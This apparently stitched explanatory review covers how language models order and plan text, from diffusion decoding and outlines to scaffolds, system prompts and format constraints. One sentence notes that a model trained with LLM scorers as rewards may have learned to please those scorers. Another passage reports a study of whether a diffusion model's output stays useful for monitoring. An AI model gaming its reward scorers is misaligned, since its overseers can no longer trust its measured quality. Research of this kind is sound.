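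DiffusionGemma's speed advantage also depends on how many requests the system handles at once. One pass of DiffusionGemma takes 3.2 times as long as a pass of Gemma 4 that produces a single token. The longer pass is worthwhile when the processor would otherwise be idle while waiting for data from memory. With more than about 32 simultaneous requests, the processor is already busy, and Gemma 4 produces more text in total.

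Inception released Mercury 3 on October 19, 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model generates 1,068 tokens per second and outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks, at four to eight times their speed. Those two are fast, inexpensive models, not the strongest from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercury 3 has more than 40 times as many parameters as the first Mercury, and Inception argues that diffusion models improve with scale just as autoregressive ones do.

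Another approach uses diffusion only for speed. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) describes Uno, a family of models that adds a small set of diffusion weights to ordinary autoregressive weights. The diffusion weights produce several tokens at once, but the output still follows the autoregressive model's left-to-right probabilities. Uno was up to three times faster than the model it was based on. The 8-billion-parameter version beat DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on every benchmark tested for tool use, coding and long-context reasoning.

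### The order that diffusion models use

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded when DiffusionGemma first accepted each token in 600 responses. They measured the order with a version of Kendall's τ, a correlation between the pass in which a token appears and its position in the text:

τ = (C − D) / √[(C + D) × n(n − 1)/2]

Here n is the number of tokens, C is the number of pairs in which the earlier token appears first, and D is the number in which the later token does. Pairs whose tokens appear in the same pass count toward neither. Writing one token at a time from left to right gives a τ of 1, and an order unrelated to position gives about 0. The answer about the train has 16 pairs in the usual order and 6 in reverse, so its τ is 10/√(22 × 28), or 0.40.

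DiffusionGemma's scores were mostly a little higher than that:

| Kind of text | τ | Pairs accepted in the same pass |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19% |
| Math problems | 0.51 | 28% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 11% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 50% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 49% |
| JSON, a structured data format | −0.04 | 72% |

Prose, code and math thus appeared roughly from left to right, though nearby words were often out of order. On math problems, τ was 0.59 when Asaria and colleagues compared groups of 4 tokens and 0.91 when they compared groups of 64, so the disorder was mostly between neighboring words. JSON had no clear direction, presumably because its brackets and field names are predictable wherever they occur.

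These figures show when the software first accepted a token for a position, which isn't always when it accepted the final one. In 380 of the 600 responses, the software later reopened at least one position.

Makarov and colleagues found that the models they tested could predict every blank at once but were seldom confident of a word until most of the text before it was in place, which is a likely reason for the left-to-right tendency. They studied LLaDA, Fast-dLLM v2 and two sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, all of which keep every word once they have filled it in. They made the models write from left to right and recorded when each model's confidence in its prediction for a position first reached 0.9. For 15 to 24 percent of positions, it reached this level only when the position was the leftmost blank. For 60 to 64 percent, it did so within seven positions of that blank. Fewer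 than 1.5 percent of positions first reached this level at a distance of 16.

This resembles the short lookahead that researchers found in autoregressive models using probes, but it measures something different. A network could narrow a distant word down to two candidates, as with "noon" and "six", and still not reach the threshold.

### What filling ahead costs

When the models were free to fill any blank in a large block, they often filled one while an earlier blank was still open. In one math answer, the software wrote "miles" before the "15" that precedes it. To find out whether such choices matter, Makarov and colleagues varied two things separately: whether the software could fill blanks anywhere or only from left to right, and whether it filled one or several per pass. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K math problems solved, with blocks of 256 tokens for the first three models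 and 128 for the last:

| Model | Anywhere, several | Anywhere, one | Left to right, several | Left to right, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3B | 54.5 | 55.0 | 88.1 | 88.0 |
| Nemotron 8B | 73.8 | 73.3 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| LLaDA 8B | 35.5 | 36.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 79.4 | 82.0 | 85.4 | 86.6 |

Filling blanks out of order often made the results much worse, whereas filling several at once made little difference. Working out of order also saved almost no time. In 34 comparisons across models, tasks and block sizes, the rule that filled several blanks at once from left to right produced at least 92 percent as many tokens per pass as the rule that could fill them in any order.

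Much of the damage came from the end marker, the token that ends the text. At the start of a large block, often no prediction reaches 0.9, so the fallback fills in the most confident one. This is often an end marker near the end of the block, probably because training texts contain many such markers as padding. The rest of the answer then has to fit before it. In an earlier test setup, LLaDA's score fell from 77.7 percent with blocks of 32 tokens to 13.2 percent with a single block of 256. Allowing the end marker only at the leftmost blank raised the score to 64.5 percent, and filling every blank from left to right raised it to 79.3 percent.

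For the Nemotron models, the misplaced end marker explained nearly all of the loss on GSM8K. For Fast-dLLM v2, the loss came almost entirely from ordinary words that the software had filled in too early. LLaDA had both problems.

The fallback made only 11 to 35 percent of all choices, but 61 to 72 percent of the failures that left-to-right order avoids began with a fallback choice. The researchers then took failed answers and changed only the step where each first departed from the left-to-right version. This repaired the answer more often than changing a similar earlier step did, so the early guess itself seems to have caused many of the failures. Once a word is in place, the model has to fit the remaining text around it even if the word is a mistake, as Qwen-3 had to with the wrong verb that Hanna and Ameisen supplied.

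Filling dependent positions at the same time did little harm here because the software filled several at once only when each was nearly certain. Even so, it lowered the score on a harder set of math problems by a few percentage points. The problem grows when a system uses very few passes. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* warns of conflicting grammar between words drawn in the same pass and of occasional repetition such as "the the the". Before the last stage of training, which taught the model to work with fewer passes, it often fell into repetitive loops when limited to 48 passes per block. *Factorization-Error-Free Discrete Diffusion Language Model via Speculative Decoding* (2026) applies the accept-or-reject rule of speculative decoding to remove errors caused by filling dependent positions at the same time.

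### Whether a free order means better planning

A model that can write the end first might plan better, especially where an early choice depends on later steps, as in the star graphs. The best evidence for this comes from prompts that ask for the answer before the reasoning. Google DeepMind asked its models Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma for 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and written reasoning switched off. Gemma 4 wrote "−1", worked through the steps to −25 and corrected itself. DiffusionGemma's top answer was also −1 at first, but it changed to −15 and then to the correct −25 as the steps took shape later in the block, all within five passes.

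That example was selected, but *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports the same contrast on a set of questions graded by difficulty. Autoregressive models became significantly less accurate when they had to give the answer first, while masked diffusion models kept their accuracy.

This advantage doesn't require latent planning. In the arithmetic example, the intermediate steps were already tokens in the unfinished block, so the network could use them to revise the answer. An autoregressive model gets much the same benefit by writing its reasoning before its answer. Similarly, in the answer about the train, the model chooses "noon" based on the later word "four", which is already in the text rather than only in a hidden state.

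DiffusionGemma carries some information between passes that the tokens don't contain. It averages the embeddings of all possible tokens at each position, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the result into the next pass, so tokens that the software didn't draw can still influence the next prediction. The method by Zhuang and colleagues similarly gave autoregressive models back their discarded distributions. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports initial evidence that the model reasons in a different order from the finished text. The paper also finds that DiffusionGemma's output is about as useful for monitoring as Gemma 4's.

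Sudoku is a natural test of free order because the easiest square to fill can be anywhere in the grid. DiffusionGemma solved none of the puzzles at first. After Google DeepMind fine-tuned a small set of added weights on Sudoku, it solved 84 percent and needed about 11 passes instead of 41. The model could already fill squares in any order before fine-tuning, so that freedom alone wasn't enough. To find out whether it mattered after fine-tuning, researchers would have to compare the model with an autoregressive one fine-tuned on the same puzzles.

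On other reasoning problems, free order can narrow the range of solutions that a model finds. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compares free order with left-to-right order by Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Free order was competitive on a single attempt but gained less from additional ones, and the problems it solved were largely a subset of those that left-to-right order solved. The proposed explanation is that the software fills in easy words first and postpones the uncertain ones, where solutions would diverge, so that by the time it reaches them, the surrounding text has ruled out most of the alternatives.

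Jeon and colleagues attribute most of this loss to low-confidence remasking, which the original comparison used. When they switched LLaDA to the rule that chooses a position first and then draws a word, its Pass@k became comparable to that of left-to-right order. The new rule still postponed uncertain words, so postponing them can't have been the main cause of the loss.

They then changed only the first step, having the software start with the most uncertain position in the answer instead of the most certain one. LLaDA's attempts became more varied, and its Pass@k rose above that of left-to-right order. The benefit came from starting the attempts differently. This helps when a model can try many times, but it doesn't show that the model had worked out where any one attempt would lead.

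## How a written plan changes the text that follows

The plans that researchers have found in hidden states are mostly short, and models don't form them reliably. One view is that dependable planning happens in text and software around the model. A *written plan* is an outline, draft or chain of reasoning that a model generates and then uses as input. A *scaffold* is software that calls a model repeatedly and passes text, tools and results between the calls. The evidence for this view is strong for puzzles whose answers a program can check. Written plans usually make prose longer, but there is much less evidence that they make it better.

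### A choice that stays in the input

Suppose a model ends an outline with "Conclusion: try it for one year". Every later token can attend to those words at every layer, which isn't possible with a plan that forms only in the higher layers. The software has also selected one of the possible conclusions, while a plan held only in hidden states may still include several candidates, as with "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

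When Xu and colleagues gave fine-tuned models star graphs deeper than those in their training data, most wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm. The models had apparently started the backward search correctly but stopped too soon. Writing down each node also lets a model continue the search from the last one.

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, built a model that writes books from a written plan. They had other models summarize about 6,000 public-domain books by scene, by chapter and as a whole. Then they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to work in reverse, turning a user's request into a plan and the plan into the original book. While this model wrote a chapter, roughly half of its attention went to the plan and other earlier text. In one first chapter, attention to the plan's list of "world rules" rose where the story turned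 to factions and their alliances. Attention shows where a model can get information, but not whether that information changes the text. A stronger test would be to change one line of the plan and see whether the chapter changes to match.

### The same 600 words, with and without an outline

Suppose a user asks for 600 words on whether a town should close its main street to cars on weekends. In a direct answer, the model starts with the first sentence of the essay. If it works from an outline, it first writes something like this:

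1. The proposal (80 words)
2. Benefits for shops and cafés (150 words)
3. The main objection: deliveries and access for disabled residents (150 words)
4. A reply: permits and early-morning deliveries (140 words)
5. Conclusion: try it for one year (80 words)

If both essays have the same structure, the outline moves most of the large decisions forward:

| Decision | Direct answer | From the outline |
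|---|---|---|
| Main objection | Around word 230 | Before the first sentence |
| Reply to the objection | Around word 380 | Before the first sentence |
| Recommendation | Around word 520, unless the opening states it | Before the first sentence |
| Length of each part | When the model moves on | Before the first sentence |
| Examples and wording | As the model writes them | As the model writes them |

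In the direct answer, the model's hidden states may favor a one-year trial from the start, but sampling a different token in the second paragraph could still lead to another recommendation. With the outline, the model can announce the trial in the introduction and leave deliveries until after the part about shops.

However, the model still writes the outline in order, from the first point to the last. If it overlooks a more serious objection when it writes point 3, it will carefully answer a weaker one in the essay.

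### The order of writing and the order of reading

With a written plan, the order in which the model generates tokens can differ from the order in which the reader sees them:

| Procedure | What the model generates, in order | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | Reasoning, then the answer | The answer, sometimes with the reasoning or a summary of it |
| Outline, then sections | The outline, then each section in turn | The sections in the same order, usually without the outline |
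| Skeleton-of-thought | A short list of points, then all the points at the same time | The finished points in numbered order |
| Draft, critique, revision | A full draft, comments on it, then a new version | The last version |
| Agent editing a file | Changes anywhere in the file, in any order | The file from top to bottom |

When these procedures use an autoregressive model, each call still produces its tokens from left to right. The software creates the new order by hiding, joining or replacing text.

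The difference is greatest with an editing agent. The model writes a command that identifies a passage and supplies its replacement, and the software changes the file. *R2-Write* (2026) uses a similar form in its training data, where the model quotes the exact original text and then gives the new version. An agent might draft the whole essay about the main street, decide on a one-year trial only at the end, and then replace the introduction to announce it. The reader would then start with the text the model wrote last. The model hasn't revised any token it emitted, because the old introduction is still in the record of its earlier output.

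### Writing section by section

*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) traces writing from outlines back to neural story generators of 2018 and 2019. Two well-known systems followed in 2024. *Beyond Outlining* (2025) describes STORM as a system in which several agents prepared an outline for an article based on retrieved sources. LongWriter used a planning procedure to produce long texts and then trained a model on them.

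In *LongEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to write one section at a time. They summarized each section of 50 research papers in four or five sentences and asked models to write the papers from these summaries. In the direct condition, the model wrote the whole paper in one pass. In the other condition, the software requested one section at a time and added each finished section to the input for the next. The model had the summaries as a plan in both conditions, so the comparison measures the effect of the software loop, not of the plan.

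The table gives scores out of 100, first for the direct condition and then for writing by section. A higher repetition score means less repetition.

| Model | Length reached | Following the plan | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 → 93 | 82 → 87 | 82 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58 → 98 | 84 → 88 | 40 → 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 → 97 | 86 → 86 | 50 → 60 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 17 → 75 | 75 → 78 | 73 → 60 |

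The loop mainly made the papers longer. Most of these models could meet a request for up to 400 words but fell far short when asked for more than 4,000, and the loop turns one long request into several short ones. Repetition got worse for five of the nine models tested, including GPT-4o. GPT-4o's increase may be partly because the papers it wrote without the loop were only about a fifth of the required length, which left less room for repetition.

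Song's experiment comes closer to testing the outline itself. He ran seven procedures on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each started from an existing chapter or book, and the outline procedures extracted an outline from it before writing a new text. The model then scored the results from 0 to 10 on two scales, one for stories and one for writing in general:

| Procedure | Model calls | Characters per single chapter | Story score | Writing score |
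|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 2,419 | 6.07 | 6.70 |
| "Think step by step" | 1 | 2,833 | 5.93 | 6.17 |
| Self-critique and revision | 2 | 3,262 | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| CogWriter (outline) | 2 | 3,346 | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| Dome (outline) | 1 or more | 3,665 | 5.57 | 6.08 |
| StoryWriter (outline) | 3–5 | 4,142 | 5.74 | 6.19 |
| SuperWriter (outline) | 4–5 | 6,596 | 6.50 | 6.61 |

All four outline procedures produced longer chapters than the direct call, but only SuperWriter, which sets a word count for each paragraph, had a higher story score, and none had a higher writing score. The differences could easily be due to chance, because each score is an average over nine texts whose individual scores varied widely. The same model also wrote and scored the texts, and some procedures ran with parts switched off. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect an outline alone to improve a text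 enough to justify several times as many calls.

Training a model to plan may work better than only prompting it to. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) compares two versions of a model trained with the same reinforcement learning, except that one wrote out its thinking before the text. This version scored close to zero at first, while it was learning the format, but later overtook the other on writing quality and length. Its thinking also grew longer during training. The scores came from the same automatic scorers that supplied the rewards, so the model may partly have learned to produce what they rate highly.

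### Expanding the points in parallel

In *Skeleton-of-Thought*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2023) used an outline mainly to save time. They first prompted the model for a skeleton of 3 to 10 points, each 3 to 5 words long. The software then made a separate request for each point. Each request contained the question, the whole skeleton and an instruction to expand that point in one or two sentences. The requests ran at the same time, and the software joined the answers in numbered order.

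The procedure more than doubled the speed of 8 of the 12 models tested, with a maximum speedup of 2.39 times. The answers were generally one to two times as long as ordinary ones. According to a GPT-4 judge, they were at least as good in about 60 percent of cases. They tended to be more diverse and relevant but less coherent. The procedure did well on general knowledge questions and poorly on writing, math and coding.

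The text loses coherence because the software has the model write each point without seeing the text of the others. In the essay about the main street, the model would write the reply to the objection without seeing how the objection was worded. The skeleton would include the problem with deliveries, but not the bakery that receives flour at noon, which the essay had just mentioned. *Adaptive Skeleton Graph Decoding* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the model also list which points depend on others. The software then writes independent points in parallel and passes finished text to the points that need it. This was 1.69 times as fast as ordinary generation and improved quality by up to 51 percent.

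### Drafts, critiques and revisions

A complete draft is the most detailed plan a model can write. *APRES* (2026) describes a revision loop for scientific papers. One agent scores the paper against a rubric and comments on it, and a second agent proposes changes. The software scores the new version, keeps the best one so far and repeats the process. The second agent has the paper's ending in its input when it rewrites the opening, whereas an autoregressive model writing a first draft writes the opening before the ending exists.

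How much revision helps depends on the quality of the critique. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that free-form self-critique is unreliable and that developers increasingly base revision on checkers, such as programs that run the code a model has written. It describes a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Accuracy improved less, and did so less consistently. The revisions also moved the text toward the revising model's usual style instead of correcting the draft's errors.

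A critique meant to improve factual quality therefore has to draw on something outside the draft. *LongSumEval* (2026) checks summaries of long documents with questions and answers, then turns the failures into specific instructions for revision. It argues that generic criticism gives a model too little guidance to correct a long text.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) reports that models don't always correct a draft's faults, even when given a complete and correct account of them. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) finds that agents that write research reports are unreliable at revising them over several turns.

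### What human readers prefer

Most of the quality scores above come from language models, whose judgments can differ sharply from those of human readers. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of stories of 400 to 600 words. One story in each pair came from a model that reasons before it answers. The readers preferred that story 55.2 percent of the time, while a panel of language models gave it the higher overall score in 59 of the 60 pairs.

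The readers' preference also depended on the models. They chose GPT-5 over the older GPT-4o in 60 to 63 percent of cases, but these models differ in many ways besides reasoning. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is a better test because R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning. Readers chose R1's stories only 42.9 percent of the time, which could be due to chance. They also disagreed with each other nearly as often as if they had chosen at random. The language models tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which were more common in the reasoning models' stories.

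Plans made for fiction have done better with human readers. *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) compared a system that plans a story's keyframes with a plain language model. Three raters experienced in creative writing judged 30 pairs of stories without knowing which system wrote each one. They preferred the planned story in 73.3 percent of judgments overall and in 84.4 percent for characterization. In *STORYTELLER* (2025), readers comparing stories from a plot-planning system and GPT-4o preferred the planned ones 91 percent of the time. These experiments compare whole systems, so other parts of the software may explain some of the advantage.

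### When the text departs from the plan

A model can attend to a plan and still not follow it. Zierstek and colleagues rated how closely each chapter followed its own plan on a scale from 1 to 7 and converted the ratings to percentages. The average was 73.1 percent for the first chapter, 65.4 percent for the second and 50.8 percent for the last. They consider this too low for writing whole books reliably.

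Details also got lost between one level of the plan and the next. For original fiction, the short preview of the book matched the user's request at 93.7 percent, but the detailed plan matched the preview at only 54.2 percent. The first chapter matched the detailed plan at 39.2 percent. The plans also made up about 39 percent of all the tokens in the training data.

Models fail in a similar way to follow instructions for very long texts. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) asked models for texts of up to 500 sections, with special requirements for some of them. When asked for 500 sections, 100 of which had a requirement, no model wrote more than 40 of those 100 correctly. Two models wrote fewer correct sections when asked for 500 than when asked for 200.

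According to *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), research agents often rely on a few sources and repeat the same material in several sections with slightly different wording. An outline can encourage this repetition if two of its points call for the same evidence. In the essay about the main street, a survey of shoppers could appear under both the benefits and the conclusion.

The permanence that makes a written plan useful also preserves its mistakes. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) notes that when software writes from an outline in sequence, an early inconsistency often spreads to everything after it, and that a rigid outline makes large revisions difficult. If the outline of a mystery has the victim alone in a locked house and a later point requires a witness, the model has to contradict one of those points or invent an explanation. Models in earlier experiments similarly followed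 reasoning that researchers had deliberately made wrong. *Beyond Outlining* alternates between planning and writing so that the plan can change as the text develops.

### Whether models need outside checkers

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that planning has to involve outside software. They argue that autoregressive models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, and that apparent successes come from retrieving something similar to the training data, though they accept that models are good at suggesting ideas. They propose a framework called LLM-Modulo, in which a model suggests a plan, outside checkers test it, and the model tries again using their criticism. Any plan that passes is correct if the checkers are sound, but whether the system finds a plan still depends on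 the model's suggestions.

Their main evidence was PlanBench, a set of planning problems with answers that a program can verify. In its Blocksworld tasks, the model has to rearrange stacks by moving one block at a time. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3 percent of them. In "Mystery" Blocksworld, which disguises the names of the actions and objects but keeps the same logic, it solved 4.3 percent. The names don't affect a conventional planning program, so the drop suggested that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording. Asking GPT-4 to criticize its own answers made its results worse on graph-coloring puzzles, because it sometimes rejected a correct answer and ended with a wrong one.

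Newer models have overturned the first half of this argument. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, compared models working alone with a scaffold in which the model translates the problem into a formal language and a conventional planner solves it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The first four tasks are from PlanBench and the last is from a Google benchmark:

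| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on PlanBench but barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's, which were already good without it. How much each model wrote before answering could explain part of this difference. On trip planning, the scaffold didn't help either model.

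PlanBench is also easy by current standards. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. They wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, including some with up to 477 blocks. Without outside tools, GPT-3.5 solved none of the new problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner, limited to 30 minutes per problem, solved 234.

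Disguising all the names reduced GPT-5's total to 152 but Gemini 3.1 Pro's only to 231. Gemini's reasoning shows that it recognized four of the eight kinds of problem despite the disguise, so familiarity may have helped it on those. On the four it did not recognize, it solved only seven fewer problems than before.

These results support the view that dependable planning happens in text, since the successful models write out long reasoning first. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single disguised problem. The results don't support the claim that models need outside software to find a plan. Checking plans is still worthwhile, because even the best model failed on 115 problems, and a user can't reliably tell whether a plan of several hundred steps is valid by reading it. Corrêa and colleagues used a validation program to decide which plans to count.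 The conventional planners also used far less computing power than the language models, often needing only seconds on a single processor core.

Most prose has no equivalent of that program. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that essays have no formal standard, which makes it hard to tell whether a model's self-criticism helped. Software can check that the essay about the main street has 600 words, covers all five points and doesn't repeat a sentence, but it can't prove that the reply answers the objection or that a one-year trial follows from the argument.

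## How wrapper prompts and meta-prompts change the paragraphs

A chat model doesn't write most of the text it reads before answering, and the user may have typed only one line of it. A *wrapper prompt* is text, such as a system prompt, that software puts around the user's message before the model reads it. A *meta-prompt* is a prompt that has a model write, improve or coordinate other prompts. Both can determine a paragraph's length, format and order before the model writes its first word, so their effects are easy to mistake for the model's own planning.

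### What the model reads when a user types one line

Suppose a user types "Should our town close its main street to cars on weekends?" The software joins this line to other text using a *chat template*, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where each message begins and whether it comes from the developer, the user or the model. The last marker opens the model's turn, and the model continues from there as it would continue any text. The full input might contain these parts, in an order that varies between products:

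| Part | Who supplies it | Possible effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, including format rules | The developer | One short paragraph without a list |
| Tool descriptions | The developer | A web search before the answer |
| Stored memory and preferences | Earlier chats and the user's settings | A mention of the user's bakery |
| Earlier turns | The user and the model | The same layout as the last answer |
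| The typed line | The user | The topic |
| Retrieved documents | Search software | Visitor numbers from another town |
| Reminders | The developer | The early format rules still apply late in a long chat |

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is the published system prompt for one of the company's chat models. It is thousands of words long, many of them about safety and products. Under its style rules, the model should write in a warm tone, with short, direct sentences and brief caveats, and ask no more than one question per response. It may use lists when the user asks for them or when the content has enough parts to need them, and it should avoid certain words, such as "genuinely" and "honestly".

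Under one wrapper rule, a response to a request for persuasive writing about a policy should end with opposing views or disputes about the facts. A user who asked for the case for closing the main street would get a last paragraph about, say, the effect on deliveries. The wrapper required that ending from the start, though a reader might think the model had been working toward it.

The wrapper contains more text than the published prompt. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that its published prompt does not mention. The model's reply gave the tool's rules and attributed them to additional blocks of text, which the software adds for features such as memory and web search. This explanation comes from the model itself, but the reply did include rules that are missing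 from the published prompt.

Willison also noticed that the current date appears only near the end of the prompt, which makes sense because the software can reuse the keys and values stored in the KV cache only up to the first token that differs. If the date were at the top, the network would have to process the whole prompt again whenever the date changed.

Different parts of the input can conflict. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes an order of priority: system messages, then the user's messages, then text from the model and its tools. The chat template only labels the messages. A model follows the order because of its training, so it can fail to follow it.

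### How the same weights produce a different paragraph

A wrapper changes the text on which every token's probability depends, but not the model's weights. It is a condition in every factor of the chain-rule product, so the model can attend to it directly at each token. It also affects later tokens indirectly by changing the earlier tokens they depend on.

The indirect effect alone can be large. Suppose that without a wrapper the model opens its answer about the main street with a heading 60 percent of the time and with an ordinary sentence 40 percent of the time. After a heading, it writes a bulleted list 90 percent of the time, and after a sentence, 10 percent. The chance of a list is

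0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Now suppose that a wrapper directly changes only the opening, making the model start with a heading just 5 percent of the time. The chance of a list also falls, to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.14.

This works whether or not the model plans ahead. A wrapper might also change a plan in the hidden states, but nearly all experiments on prompts measure only the output, so they can't show whether it does.

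### Where the instructions stand

Developers often assume that a rule has more force in the system prompt than in the user's message. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested this by asking five models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules covered features such as the word count, the first word and the closing sentence, and the rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed all of them, averaged over both placements and four layouts:

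| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |

Each added rule is another chance to fail, so some decline is inevitable. But if Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably at 40 rules as at 10, about 77 percent of its essays would have been perfect (0.94⁴, allowing for rounding). Only 24 percent were, which suggests that the rules interfered with each other, even though the added ones were mostly simple.

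The placement of the rules had no consistent effect across models. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no detectable difference for Sonnet 5.

*SCOPE* (2025) tested an agent that writes guidelines for itself as it works. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, the agent solved 33 percent of the tasks without guidelines, 41 percent with them in the user prompt and 46 percent with them in the system prompt. It made fewer errors along the way with the guidelines in the user prompt than in the system prompt. The paper suggests that it solved fewer tasks that way because it followed the guidelines too strictly and stopped exploring too soon.

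Moving text to the system prompt usually also moves it ahead of the user's question, so these comparisons can confuse the effect of message type with that of position. Ni (2026) separated the two in *Position Matters More Than Channel*. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it almost never got wrong without help, and added a note to the input that named a wrong option. When the note only stated the wrong answer, the error rate was 10.9 percent with the note in the system message and 21.7 percent with it after the options. When the note also gave a persuasive false argument, position had the opposite effect, with an error rate of 67.2 percent when the note came before the question and 40.4 percent when it came after the options.

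Moving the note from the end of the system message to the top of the user's message, still before the question, changed the error rate by only a few points. The note's position relative to the question therefore mattered much more than the message type, at least in this one model. The attention mask may be part of the reason, because a note can affect the hidden states over the question only if it comes before the question. Ni did not look inside the model to check.

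Earlier turns can have a lasting effect too. In another experiment, the model first answered a question wrongly and then received a note with the right answer. It corrected itself 80 percent of the time when its first answer was no longer in the input, and 23 percent when the answer and its reasoning were still there. Presenting the same text as another participant's work had a similar effect, so a preference for its own words doesn't fully explain the result.

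The order of the source data can also affect what a reader sees first. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) describes financial questions that did not specify which of two plans the user meant. When models gave figures for both, the plan in the first column of the data came first in 130 of 145 answers. Swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs. Both figures were correct and labeled, but their order usually followed the table's layout rather than a judgment about which plan mattered more.

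### Wording, roles and length

Prompt changes that mean nothing to a human reader can also affect a model's performance. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only separators, capital letters and spacing, and the accuracy of some models changed by up to 76 points. Layout still matters in newer models, though less predictably. In Eliav's essay test, four of the five models did about equally well whether the rules came as plain lines, flowing prose or a table. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was given 40 rules, and the share it followed was 18 points lower when they came as prose instead of plain lines. In many of its failures, it wrote only what seemed to be a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay.

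The layout of long documents had a larger effect. When Haiku 4.5 looked for facts in an invented reference work of about 128,000 tokens, it answered 38 percent of questions correctly with the work in plain lines and 82 to 87 percent in the other three layouts. But plain lines were the best layout for Sonnet 5 with about 512,000 tokens of text, so there is no safe general rule for formatting retrieved text.

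Many wrappers give the model a role, such as "You are an experienced town planner". *mimeo* (2026) reviews several studies of such prompts. In one study of 162 roles, adding a role did not reliably improve accuracy. In another, which used 38 expert roles and 1,140 open-ended questions, the roles made answers sound more expert but less clear. A role therefore seems to change the style of an answer more than its quality.

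*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares 72 system prompts with no system prompt. The prompts changed a model's general readiness to comply or refuse (response bias) more than its ability to tell which requests are harmful (discriminability).

Instructions about length work within limits, and their effect depends on the model. In *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025), the system prompt "Please write as concisely as possible" raised the average conciseness score from 45 to 57 out of 100 and lowered correctness by 1.7 points. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that a request for brevity shortened large models' answers by 60 percent, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but small models' by only 15 percent.

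Making models write more is harder. In *LIFEBench* (2025), every model could write at least 512 words on request, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently reached 8,192. A wrapper can only select among texts the model is able to produce.

### Strict output formats

Software often needs an answer in a fixed format such as JSON. Developers can request the format in the prompt. They can also enforce it with *constrained decoding*, in which the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others:

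P′(x) = P(x) / (sum of P over all valid tokens), if x is valid; otherwise 0

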